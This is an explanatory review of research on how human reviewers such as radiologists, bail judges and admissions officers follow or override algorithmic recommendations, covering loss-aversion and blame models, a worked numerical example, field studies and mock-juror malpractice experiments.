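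The extra losses matter most in hard cases. A reviewer who is certain of the answer can override the AI without fear of being wrong, so the thresholds make no difference. When a mistake is quite likely whichever action the reviewer takes, agreeing with the AI can become the main consideration. For this reason, McLaughlin and Spiess expect reviewers with less experience, or less information about the case, to depend more on the recommendation. That pattern wouldn't confirm the model, though, because a reviewer who knows little also has good reason to learn more from the AI.

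### Where the extra losses come from

McLaughlin and Spiess derive the two losses from prospect theory by assuming that reviewers compare their result with what would have happened had they followed the AI. Suppose it recommends recall and the radiologist is thinking of sending the woman home. If she has cancer, the radiologist ends up worse off than the reference point by c_II. If she is healthy, the radiologist ends up better off by c_I, having avoided a false alarm. A loss-averse radiologist multiplies the first amount by λ, and so sends her home only if

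p × λ × c_II ≤ (1 − p) × c_I

where p is the probability of cancer. This holds when p is at or below c_I / (c_I + λ × c_II), which is the model's threshold after a "safe" recommendation with Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II. The same steps for a "risky" recommendation give Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I. These are the formulas behind the thresholds of 5% and 18% for the radiologist who counted losses double.

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the AI's recommendation is the reviewer's reference point, and their derivation depends on this. A radiologist who sends almost every woman home might use sending a patient home as the reference point, whatever the AI recommends. The AI could then change the radiologist's estimate of the risk, but loss aversion would not make its advice any harder to reject.

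The risk of blame can make an AI recommendation the default even for a reviewer who isn't loss averse. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment didn't depart from accepted practice, which may be harder if they overrode an AI recommendation. A manager who hired someone against an algorithm's advice will find the decision harder to defend if the person performs badly.

But reviewers are probably blamed more for one kind of error than the other. If a judge jails a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody sees the mistake, because nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have trouble with an insurer but is unlikely to be sued. Blame should therefore make Δ_II large and Δ_I small, whereas loss aversion produces both in proportion to the costs of the two errors. This difference affects whether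 the AI makes reviewers more cautious.

### A worked example

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with two independent numbers, H for the reviewer's private evidence and M for the AI's. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad whenever H + M is at least 1. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 3, so the threshold is 25%. The AI recommends "safe" when M is above 1/2 and "risky" otherwise.

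A reviewer without AI knows only H, so for them the probability of a bad outcome is H. They take the safe action when H is above 0.25, which is 75% of the time, and their expected loss is 0.375 per case.

When the AI recommends "safe", the reviewer learns that M is in the upper half, so the probability of a bad outcome doubles to 2H, up to a maximum of 1. That probability is at most 25% only when H is at most 0.125, so the reviewer overrides 12.5% of "safe" recommendations. After a "risky" recommendation, the probability is zero up to H = 1/2 and 2H − 1 above that. It exceeds 25% when H is above 0.625, so the reviewer overrides 37.5% of "risky" recommendations. The expected loss falls to 0.1875, half of what it was without AI.

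Suppose next that the reviewer fears blame for a miss after a "safe" recommendation, with Δ_II = 3 and Δ_I = 0. The threshold after "safe" drops from 25% to 14.3% (1/7). The reviewer takes the risky action only if H is at most 1/14, and overrides 7.1% of "safe" recommendations.

A loss-averse reviewer with λ = 2 has the same Δ_II of 3, but also a Δ_I of 1. The threshold after a "risky" recommendation rises to 40%, and overrides of these recommendations drop to 30%.

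| Reviewer | Overrides of "safe" | Overrides of "risky" | Safe actions overall | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 75.0% | 0.375 |
| Advice, no extra loss | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.188 |
| Advice and blame (Δ_II = 3) | 7.1% | 37.5% | 65.2% | 0.193 |
| Advice and loss aversion (λ = 2) | 7.1% | 30.0% | 61.4% | 0.204 |
| Always follows the AI | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0.500 |

Over-adherence does little damage in this example. Blame reduces the benefit of the advice by about 3%, and loss aversion reduces it by about 9%. A λ of 2 is close to the average Brown and colleagues found, so the example doesn't understate ordinary loss aversion, at least for money.

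Good advice on its own makes the reviewer less cautious, because they have less uncertainty to guard against. Blame raises the share of cases in which they take the safe action from 62.5% to 65.2%, which is still lower than without AI. Loss aversion instead lowers the share slightly, to 61.4%.

This happens even though the penalty for defying a "safe" recommendation is three times the penalty for defying a "risky" one. The threshold falls by 11 points after "safe" but rises by 15 after "risky". With Δ_I at 1, Δ_II would have to exceed 6 for the two recommendations together to make this reviewer more cautious than an adviser's information alone would. The model therefore predicts over-adherence in both directions, and more caution only if the penalty for defying "safe" recommendations is much larger. A hospital that compared recall rates before and after introducing the AI would see a fall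 with all three kinds of advised reviewer, so it couldn't tell from the comparison which kind it had.

### When advice is worse than none

If a reviewer understands the AI's advice and feels no extra loss from being wrong after overriding it, the advice can't make their decisions worse on average, because they can always ignore it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this guarantee fails when the reviewer does feel that extra loss. In their argument, the AI knows much less than the reviewer, but the reviewer dreads being wrong after an override so much that they follow the advice anyway. The reviewer's decisions then have little to do with the right answer.

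In the worked example, a reviewer who always follows the AI has an expected loss of 0.5, versus 0.375 for one who works alone. But the advised reviewer does worse than the unaided one only when loss aversion is extreme, with λ reaching about 14.

With a weaker AI, ordinary loss aversion is enough to make a reviewer's decisions worse than they would be with no AI. Suppose the AI chooses its recommendation by tossing a coin, and the reviewer knows this. The probability of a bad outcome is then H whatever the AI recommends, so a sensible reviewer would keep the 25% threshold. A reviewer with a λ of 2 who still takes the recommendation as the reference point lowers the threshold to 14.3% after a "safe" recommendation and raises it to 40% after a "risky" one. Their expected loss is 0.409, higher than with no AI. This risk is greatest when a mediocre tool advises well-informed reviewers, and a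 tool that is good on average may still be mediocre for some kinds of patient.

Over-adherence could help in one case, when the reviewer and the designer disagree about how bad each error is. The model assumes that they agree. But if a radiologist recalls far more women than the hospital thinks right, pressure to follow the AI may bring the radiologist's decisions closer to what the hospital wants, even though some of the radiologist's own evidence goes unused.

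AI advice can also do harm without becoming a default. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them, yet it didn't improve their diagnoses on average. They did better with it when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Part of the explanation is automation neglect, which means giving the AI too little weight, but in the researchers' model a reviewer who makes only that mistake still benefits from the AI. The harm comes from also treating the AI's prediction and one's own reading as independent evidence. Both came from the same X-ray, so the radiologists counted some of the evidence twice. Showing that reviewers do worse with AI isn't enough to show that they treat its advice as a default.

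### Telling a default from other reasons to follow the AI

The most direct test is to ask reviewers for both a probability and a decision. In the worked example, a reviewer who only learns from the AI switches to the safe action when they put the risk at 25%, whichever recommendation they see. One who treats the recommendation as a default switches at 14.3% after a "safe" recommendation and at 40% after a "risky" one. A default could therefore explain why a reviewer who sees a "safe" recommendation recalls a patient whose risk they put at 20%, but would send home a patient with the same estimated risk if the AI had given no advice. However, people may adjust the probability they report to fit their decision. Researchers can get round this by also varying the advice itself.

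**Learning from the advice.** If reviewers follow the AI only for its information, its recommendation should have no effect once they have that information. An experimenter could test this by showing everyone the same risk score and varying only the action that the AI names. Reviewers' decisions would lean towards the named action if it had become their default, but would stay the same if they were only using the information. Reviewers would need to know how the experimenter chose the action, since they might otherwise take it as a hint that the hospital considers the score high.

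Risk scores can also create defaults if doctors read a high score as a recommendation to test, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggest. If doctors read scores above 25% that way, their decisions should jump between scores of 24% and 26%, even though the two scores indicate almost the same risk. There would be no such jump if doctors used the score only to learn about the patient's risk. But McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a version in which the extra loss grows steadily with the score, so the absence of a jump wouldn't rule out a default.

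Researchers can distinguish anchoring from a default effect by giving reviewers advice that they know to be random. Anchoring would move reviewers' own probability estimates towards a random number, whereas a default effect would leave their estimates unchanged but make them reluctant to go against a random recommendation.

When a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation is a less reliable guide to whether it has become the default. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) and by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in which people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its advice at the start than if they first gave a provisional judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess describe this as evidence of anchoring. It could also be a default effect, because someone who has already written down an answer may treat it as the reference point and feel less pressure to agree with the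 AI.

**Saved effort.** Reviewers may look less carefully when an AI has already assessed the case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which online participants judged whether statements were true. An AI based on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, gave the probability that each statement was true. Participants spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. Some of that difference may arise because statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people. Comparing participants' work with and without the AI's assessment is a better test, and it shows a smaller effect. When participants saw the assessment, time per statement fell from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and the share of statements for which they reported using outside sources fell from 69% to 63%. The researchers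 estimate that this reduced the quality of people's own evidence only slightly. They also cite an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40%, so the size of the effect depends on the setting.

If reviewers follow the AI to save effort, those who follow it too often should have spent less time on the case or opened less of the evidence. A default can affect even reviewers who study the case as closely as they would have without AI. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could record what reviewers look at, or require them to examine the same evidence with and without AI, and check whether they still follow the AI too often.

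Overriding the AI may also take effort, for instance if the software requires a written reason. McLaughlin and Spiess model this as a fixed penalty, d, for every override, right or wrong. The threshold after "safe" becomes (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II). If d is larger than c_I, the threshold is zero and the reviewer would recall even a patient they knew to be healthy, which never happens in the main model. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite experiments by Banker and Khetani (2019) in which algorithmic advice led people to choose options that were clearly worse than others available. A fixed penalty explains those choices more easily than fear of being wrong does, provided people noticed the better option. They may instead have missed it because they stopped looking.

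Raising the stakes can help distinguish a fixed cost from loss aversion. With d = 0.5, the threshold after "safe" is 12.5% in the worked example. If both errors become ten times as costly, it rises to 23.75%, close to the normal 25%. Loss aversion multiplies the cost of an error, so its threshold stays at 14.3% however large the stakes are, provided that λ stays the same. λ may be lower for small sums, since Zeif and Yechiam found much weaker loss aversion when little money was at risk.

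**Misjudged accuracy.** A reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy will follow it too often, even without any fear of the consequences. Misunderstanding its cut-off can have a similar effect. In the worked example, an AI deciding alone would take the safe action when M was above 1/4, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that the best cut-off for advising a reviewer who feels no extra loss is 1/2. A reviewer who wrongly assumes the AI is recommending what it would do itself will treat "risky" as a stronger all-clear than it is. They will override it in 18.75% of cases instead of the 37.5% they should, which looks exactly like treating the recommendation as a default. They will also treat "safe" as weaker evidence than it is and override it too often. Their expected loss is 0.266, which is worse than the loss-averse reviewer's.

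Telling reviewers the cut-off and the AI's true accuracy, and checking that they have understood, should remove over-adherence caused by misunderstanding either, but not a default. Information may not correct every misjudgement, however. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment learned at the start that the AI's probabilities were accurate, and answered questions to check that they understood. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they still made more mistakes than they would have by copying it. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own evidence. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true.

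These fact-checkers and the radiologists both gave the AI too little weight in their estimates, but that is only weak evidence against its recommendation becoming a default. The fact-checkers didn't make a decision separate from their estimate, since the researchers counted a statement as "true" whenever a participant gave it a probability above 50%. They also had no one to answer to, and they earned the same bonus for a correct answer whether or not it agreed with the AI. The radiologists' automation neglect also concerns how they formed their beliefs. A radiologist can give the AI too little weight when estimating the risk of disease and still be reluctant to overrule it when deciding what to do.

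If reviewers still default to the AI's recommendation after these tests, researchers could make overrides private to find out whether the cause is fear of blame or loss aversion. A radiologist who fears an audit should override the AI more readily once nobody can trace the decision. Loss aversion should persist, because the radiologist would still know that following the AI would have caught a cancer they missed.

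## Do reviewers respond to the recommendation itself or to the information in it?

Courts and hospitals usually introduce an algorithm's prediction and its recommended action together, so researchers can't tell which of the two changes decisions. But in Kentucky, bail judges could already hear a risk rating for each defendant in early 2011, before a new law that June added a recommendation for most defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this delay to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone.

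A pretrial officer, who works for the court, calculated the rating from a checklist. The officer added up points, mostly for criminal history such as missed court dates and pending cases, and converted the total into a risk level: low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The officer then phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and got a decision within minutes. Judges heard the risk level but not the number of points.

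From 8 June 2011, the law recommended that judges set bail without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override a recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted judges to be far more lenient than they had been. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had given lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

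### The effect of Kentucky's recommendations

Albright examined about 131,000 cases and compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation in June 2011, with high-risk defendants, who didn't. The high-risk group shows how decisions might have changed without a recommendation. By this comparison, lenient bail became 15 percentage points more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%.

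That average includes many easy cases. To study marginal ones, Albright compared defendants close to the cutoff. People with 13 and 14 points pose almost the same risk, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it.

Only part of that gap came from the recommendation. The risk level also changes from moderate to high at the cutoff, and defendants just above it more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail 16% of the time, so this is a rise of about 40% relative to their rate.

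Officers didn't have to tell judges the risk level before June 2011, but afterwards they did. If some judges had been deciding without it, part of the 6.2 points could come from learning that a defendant was moderate risk. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the level from the gap in lenient bail between low and moderate risk, at the boundary where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%. Albright's March 2024 draft had put the increase at 50%.

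These estimates use less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed the checklist in March 2011. The earlier gaps are therefore less precise than the later ones.

The recommendation might also have given judges information that the risk levels hadn't. "Moderate" doesn't give a probability, and a judge could have inferred from the law that moderate-risk defendants were safer than the word suggests. But the rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so they had little to learn from the recommendation. This is the best evidence that the recommendation affected decisions directly.

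In bail decisions, the cautious choice is to require money or detain the defendant. Kentucky's algorithm gave lenient recommendations, which made its reviewers less cautious.

### Cover for a visible mistake

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges reputational cover. A judge who releases someone without money bail may face public anger if that person commits a crime. If the legislature recommended the release, it takes some of the blame.

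Cover makes a miss less bad for the judge. Suppose a judge treats a miss as three times as bad as needlessly requiring money, and so requires money when the risk is above 25%. If cover makes a miss only twice as bad, that threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. McLaughlin and Spiess's model also predicts a higher threshold, but because the judge would feel worse about having been needlessly strict after rejecting advice to be lenient. Cover seems more plausible if judges mainly care about their reputation, since the public rarely learns that a judge was needlessly strict. The Kentucky data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

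Albright tested two theories. If recommendations only inform judges, the law should have changed nothing. If they also make mistakes less damaging for judges, lenient bail should have become more common. It did, which counts against the first theory but does not show directly that blame was the cause. Judges may instead have felt that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or they may have found it easier not to give a reason.

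Albright's other evidence for cover is anecdotal. Judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Albright is more guarded in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, attributing the effect to changes in the cost of certain decisions without mentioning liability.

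The 2024 draft also compared Black and white defendants with the same scores and found that lenient recommendations helped the Black defendants less. This was mostly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. Albright suggests these judges may have expected less political cover, but other differences between the places could also explain the pattern.

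Two other studies that Albright cites also suggest that reviewers respond to the recommendation itself. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence, and found that judges' sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release. But the software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not account for the whole drop.

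### Judges before an election

If fear of blame makes judges follow recommendations, they should follow them more closely when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this with bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

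The sample covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced reelection in 2017. Angelova and colleagues report in their appendix that, over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm had recommended detaining, so the judges didn't usually treat its advice as binding.

An approaching election gave judges more reason to worry about releasing someone against the algorithm's advice. It didn't make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, so judges had no new reason to learn from them. Their greater agreement with detention recommendations is therefore consistent with Δ_II in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the extra loss from a miss after an override. But judges who became stricter before an election would also agree with more of these recommendations, so we can't be certain that the algorithm caused the change. The extra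 detentions did little good, since the rate at which defendants missed court or were rearrested hardly changed.

Fear of blame could therefore explain both the leniency in Kentucky and the strictness before elections. In each case judges moved towards the recommended action.

### Most judges override badly

Following an algorithm more closely is a mistake only if the reviewer's own judgement would have added something. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured what judges in a large mid-Atlantic city added.

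A judge can reduce misconduct just by detaining more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

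On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had allegedly committed a serious violent crime, they detained many more low-risk defendants in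 other cases. Fear of releasing someone who then commits a crime can evidently lead a judge to override a lenient recommendation as well as to follow a strict one.

Judges in this city responded to the recommendation. Release rates fell sharply at the score where it changed from "release" to "detain", even though defendants on either side of that score posed similar risks. The evidence of a direct effect is stronger in Kentucky, because Albright could subtract the gap that existed before recommendations were introduced. A recommendation can sway judges in close cases even if they override it too often overall. Pressure to follow this algorithm would probably have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best 10%.

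Doctors' departures from guidelines also have a mixed record. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

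### Following the AI to save effort

Reviewers may also accept a suggestion because rejecting it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online participants, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so they could control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables and marked each suggested figure as correct or incorrect.

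Half the participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. They made fewer corrections than the other half, letting more wrong figures through but also rejecting fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The typing step therefore made people readier to say "correct", much as a change in criterion would, without making them worse at the task overall.

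The obvious explanation is that people avoided the extra work. Or some of them may have found, while looking for the right figure, that the AI's figure was correct. That would explain why they made fewer mistaken corrections, but not why they let more wrong figures through.

A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. In theory, higher stakes should weaken the effect of a fixed disincentive to override, but this was a weak test because the bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate 10%. People may also have been doing their best already. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules, and a bonus wouldn't help people who didn't know those rules.

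Participants' attitudes mattered more than the bonus. Those who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate, even though they rejected more correct ones. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no difference. Beck and colleagues suggest this may be because people arrived with firm views of AI or judged each figure separately.

These participants faced no lawsuit or election, so people can accept too many suggestions even when they don't fear blame. Judges in Kentucky also had to give a reason if they set money bail against the recommendation. This took only a few words on a phone call, but even that small effort may have accounted for some of the effect. Giving a reason also put the judge on record, so the requirement could work through effort or through fear of blame.

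Reviewers sometimes override a recommendation even when doing so takes extra effort. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child welfare workers who screened calls with the help of a risk score. The workers followed the score less often when it was miscalculated, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

### Scores that don't name an action

A risk score could affect decisions even if it doesn't recommend anything, because it may make reviewers think more about risk. A judge setting bail has to weigh the chance of a new arrest against the harm of jailing someone who might lose a job or a home. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments by Green and Chen (2021) in which risk assessments changed the weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. Decisions could then serve a policy's goals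 less well even if predictions became more accurate. In such cases, the score changes the reviewer's decision threshold without making any action the default.

Lee and colleagues studied whether scores affected real decisions at a selective US university. Its admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on how likely the applicant was to be admitted given the university's past decisions. The score was meant to help officers decide where to focus, and didn't admit or reject anyone automatically.

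The researchers used the same method to build two models that were about equally accurate, training one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average. A computer chose at random which model's score the officers would see, so some applicants got a higher score by chance than the other model would have given them.

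When the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants if they saw the higher score and 4.0% if they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. Larger disagreements between the models didn't produce a consistent effect either.

Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, which rules out a large effect in percentage points. But admission was so rare that even a small effect would matter to applicants. A rise of 1.1 points from 4.0% would increase an applicant's chances by about a quarter, which is close to the 30% at the lower end of Albright's estimate for marginal cases in Kentucky.

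The admission rate rose steeply with the displayed score. Strong applicants get high scores and also impress officers, so scores and decisions would agree even if officers never looked at the scores. Without the random assignment, this pattern might have been mistaken for evidence that officers were following the algorithm.

Officers who wanted to learn from the score should also have responded to it, at least a little, since both models predicted admission well. The lack of a clear response counts against learning as much as against a default effect. Perhaps the officers had little to learn from the score. The models were trained on the university's own past decisions, and officers could read nearly everything the models used, plus recommendation letters that the models didn't use. But all the officers saw some kind of score, so the experiment can't show whether having a score at all changed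 their decisions.

Other field studies have also found small effects, so the large effect in Kentucky is unusual. In a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, Imai and colleagues found that giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores did influence sentences in Virginia, but that judges used them less over time. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on criminal justice risk tools and concluded that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

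### Radiologists who misuse the information

The most detailed evidence that experts underuse AI comes from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists did no better on average with an AI than without it. The AI gave probabilities of disease and didn't recommend an action. Its AUC was 0.85 on its own, and Agarwal and colleagues calculated that optimally combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have raised this to 0.88.

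The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account, and seeing them narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Distrust doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since only 16% said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate. They weren't using it to save effort, because they took about 4% longer with it. As in Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

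Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to the way radiologists updated their beliefs. The weighted sum in their model works with odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Here "AI's evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner would have b and d equal to 1, but the radiologists' b was 0.26.

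Their other mistake, counting the shared X-ray twice, can push an estimate in the wrong direction. A radiologist might see a shadow and put the chance of disease at 50%. The AI then gives a middling score that, on its own, would double the odds. But when a shadow like this one really is disease, the AI usually gives a much higher score, so for this patient the middling score is evidence against disease. If it should halve the odds, the right estimate is 33%. A radiologist who treats the score as independent of their own reading raises the estimate instead. With a b of 0.26, the odds rise by a factor of 2^0.26, or 1.2, and the estimate goes up to 54%.

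This kind of error could explain why the AI made radiologists worse when its predictions were uncertain. The AI also did harm when radiologists had been confident without it that a disease was absent, but it helped when they had been unsure. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it.

Clinical history did bring the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to an expert panel's verdict. So the radiologists could use some new information well, at least when it was of a familiar kind.

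### Which explanation fits each study

In the studies where reviewers moved towards a recommendation, the advice named an action and the reviewers were judges whose mistakes could become public. The radiologists and admissions officers saw only scores, and the radiologists were reading old cases with no patient waiting. Either difference could explain why the results differ. No study here varied both the form of the advice and the reviewer's exposure to blame, and none tested an AI's recommendations on doctors treating their own patients.

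| Study | Explanation it best supports | Main alternative or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Albright, Kentucky bail | The recommendation itself, perhaps because it gives cover | Respect for the legislature, or the effort of giving a reason |
| Angelova and colleagues, elections | Fear of public blame | Judges may become stricter whatever the algorithm recommends |
| Angelova and colleagues, overrides | Most judges make too little use of the algorithm's information | Researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done |
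| Green and Chen, 2021 | Risk scores change the weight given to risk | The evidence comes from a laboratory |
| Beck and colleagues, checking figures | Saved effort | Typing a figure may also make people check more carefully |
| Lee and colleagues, admissions | Neither a default nor learning from the score | The study could have missed a modest effect |
| Agarwal and colleagues, radiology | Errors in combining the AI's information with one's own | The AI didn't recommend an action |

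## What does a reviewer stand to lose by overruling the AI?

Bail judges more closely followed recommendations to detain when an election was near. For a doctor, the comparable threat is a malpractice suit. If a radiologist clears a scan that an AI flagged, and the patient turns out to be ill, the patient's lawyer can point to the flag. Real cases of this kind are still too few to study, and most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

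### The same miss, with and without an AI

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 US adults judge a radiologist who was sued by the patient or the family for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants answered only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care, as Cheng and Shroff (2025) explain in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

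Each participant read one of five versions of the case. Two versions included an error rate for the AI. A false discovery rate of 50% means that half of the AI's flags are wrong, and a false omission rate of 1% means that one in a hundred of its all-clears is wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

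| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. But when the AI had flagged the bleed, the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. When the AI had flagged the cancer, the share was 14 points higher.

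An AI that also missed the abnormality gave the radiologist little protection. The drop from 56.3% to 50.0% could easily be chance, and the two cancer figures hardly differ. Albright suggested that a lenient recommendation protects judges from blame if a release goes badly. An AI's all-clear seems to protect radiologists much less, at least until jurors learn how rarely its all-clears are wrong. A flag therefore increases the legal risk for a radiologist who misses an abnormality, while an all-clear leaves that risk roughly unchanged.

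These figures allow a rough estimate of how far blame could move a decision threshold. Suppose a radiologist treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, cares about a miss only because they might lose in court, and has a chance of losing equal to the share of mock jurors who side with the patient. A flag on a brain scan then makes a miss 9 × 72.9/56.3, or 11.7, times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold for acting falls from 10% to 7.9%. The change would be smaller if the radiologist also cared about the patient. It could be larger if a recorded flag made patients more likely to sue, or if deliberation among jurors widened the gap.

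This radiologist weighs each error by its actual consequences for them, which are worse for a miss after a flag, so they aren't loss averse in the psychological sense. The loss-averse radiologist in the earlier example, who counted losses double, had a threshold of about 5% when recall was the starting point, a bigger shift than blame produces here. Blame and loss aversion could both affect the same decision, but they call for different remedies. Telling jurors about the AI's error rate could reduce the penalty for a miss after a flag, but it wouldn't reduce loss aversion.

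### Why error rates made jurors more lenient

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. On this account, telling jurors an AI's error rate reminds them that it can be wrong, which makes them more forgiving of the person who disagreed with it.

Jurors may also have inferred from the numbers that the bleed was probably hard to see, since an AI whose all-clears are almost always right missed it. Researchers could test this by telling jurors that the AI's all-clears are often wrong. This information should still help the radiologist if jurors only need reminding that AI is fallible, but it should help much less if they are judging how hard the case was.

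The 50% false discovery rate is harder to defend as a reason for leniency. At that rate, half of the flagged scans really do show a bleed, far above the 10% threshold in the example, so a radiologist who knows the rate has a strong reason to look again. Participants who had assumed that the AI was nearly always right would still have taken 50% as a sign that the flag meant less than they thought. The rate lowered blame by only 6 points in the cancer case, compared with 24 for the bleed. The researchers suggest that people may have seen the two illnesses or their outcomes as differing in severity.

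### Two readings instead of one

Jurors also respond to how the radiologist worked. In the same group's next experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 participants read about a patient who came to an emergency department with possible stroke symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

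*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes two versions of a case in which a radiologist missed a bleed on a scan. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read the scan once without the AI and again with it, missing the bleed both times, only 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

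The case was the same as in the earlier experiment, where 72.9% blamed the radiologist after a flag and 56.3% did without AI. The comparison is loose because different people took part, but the extra reading seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Participants may have valued the extra effort or the radiologist's independent opinion. The experiment can't separate the two because it had no group in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag.

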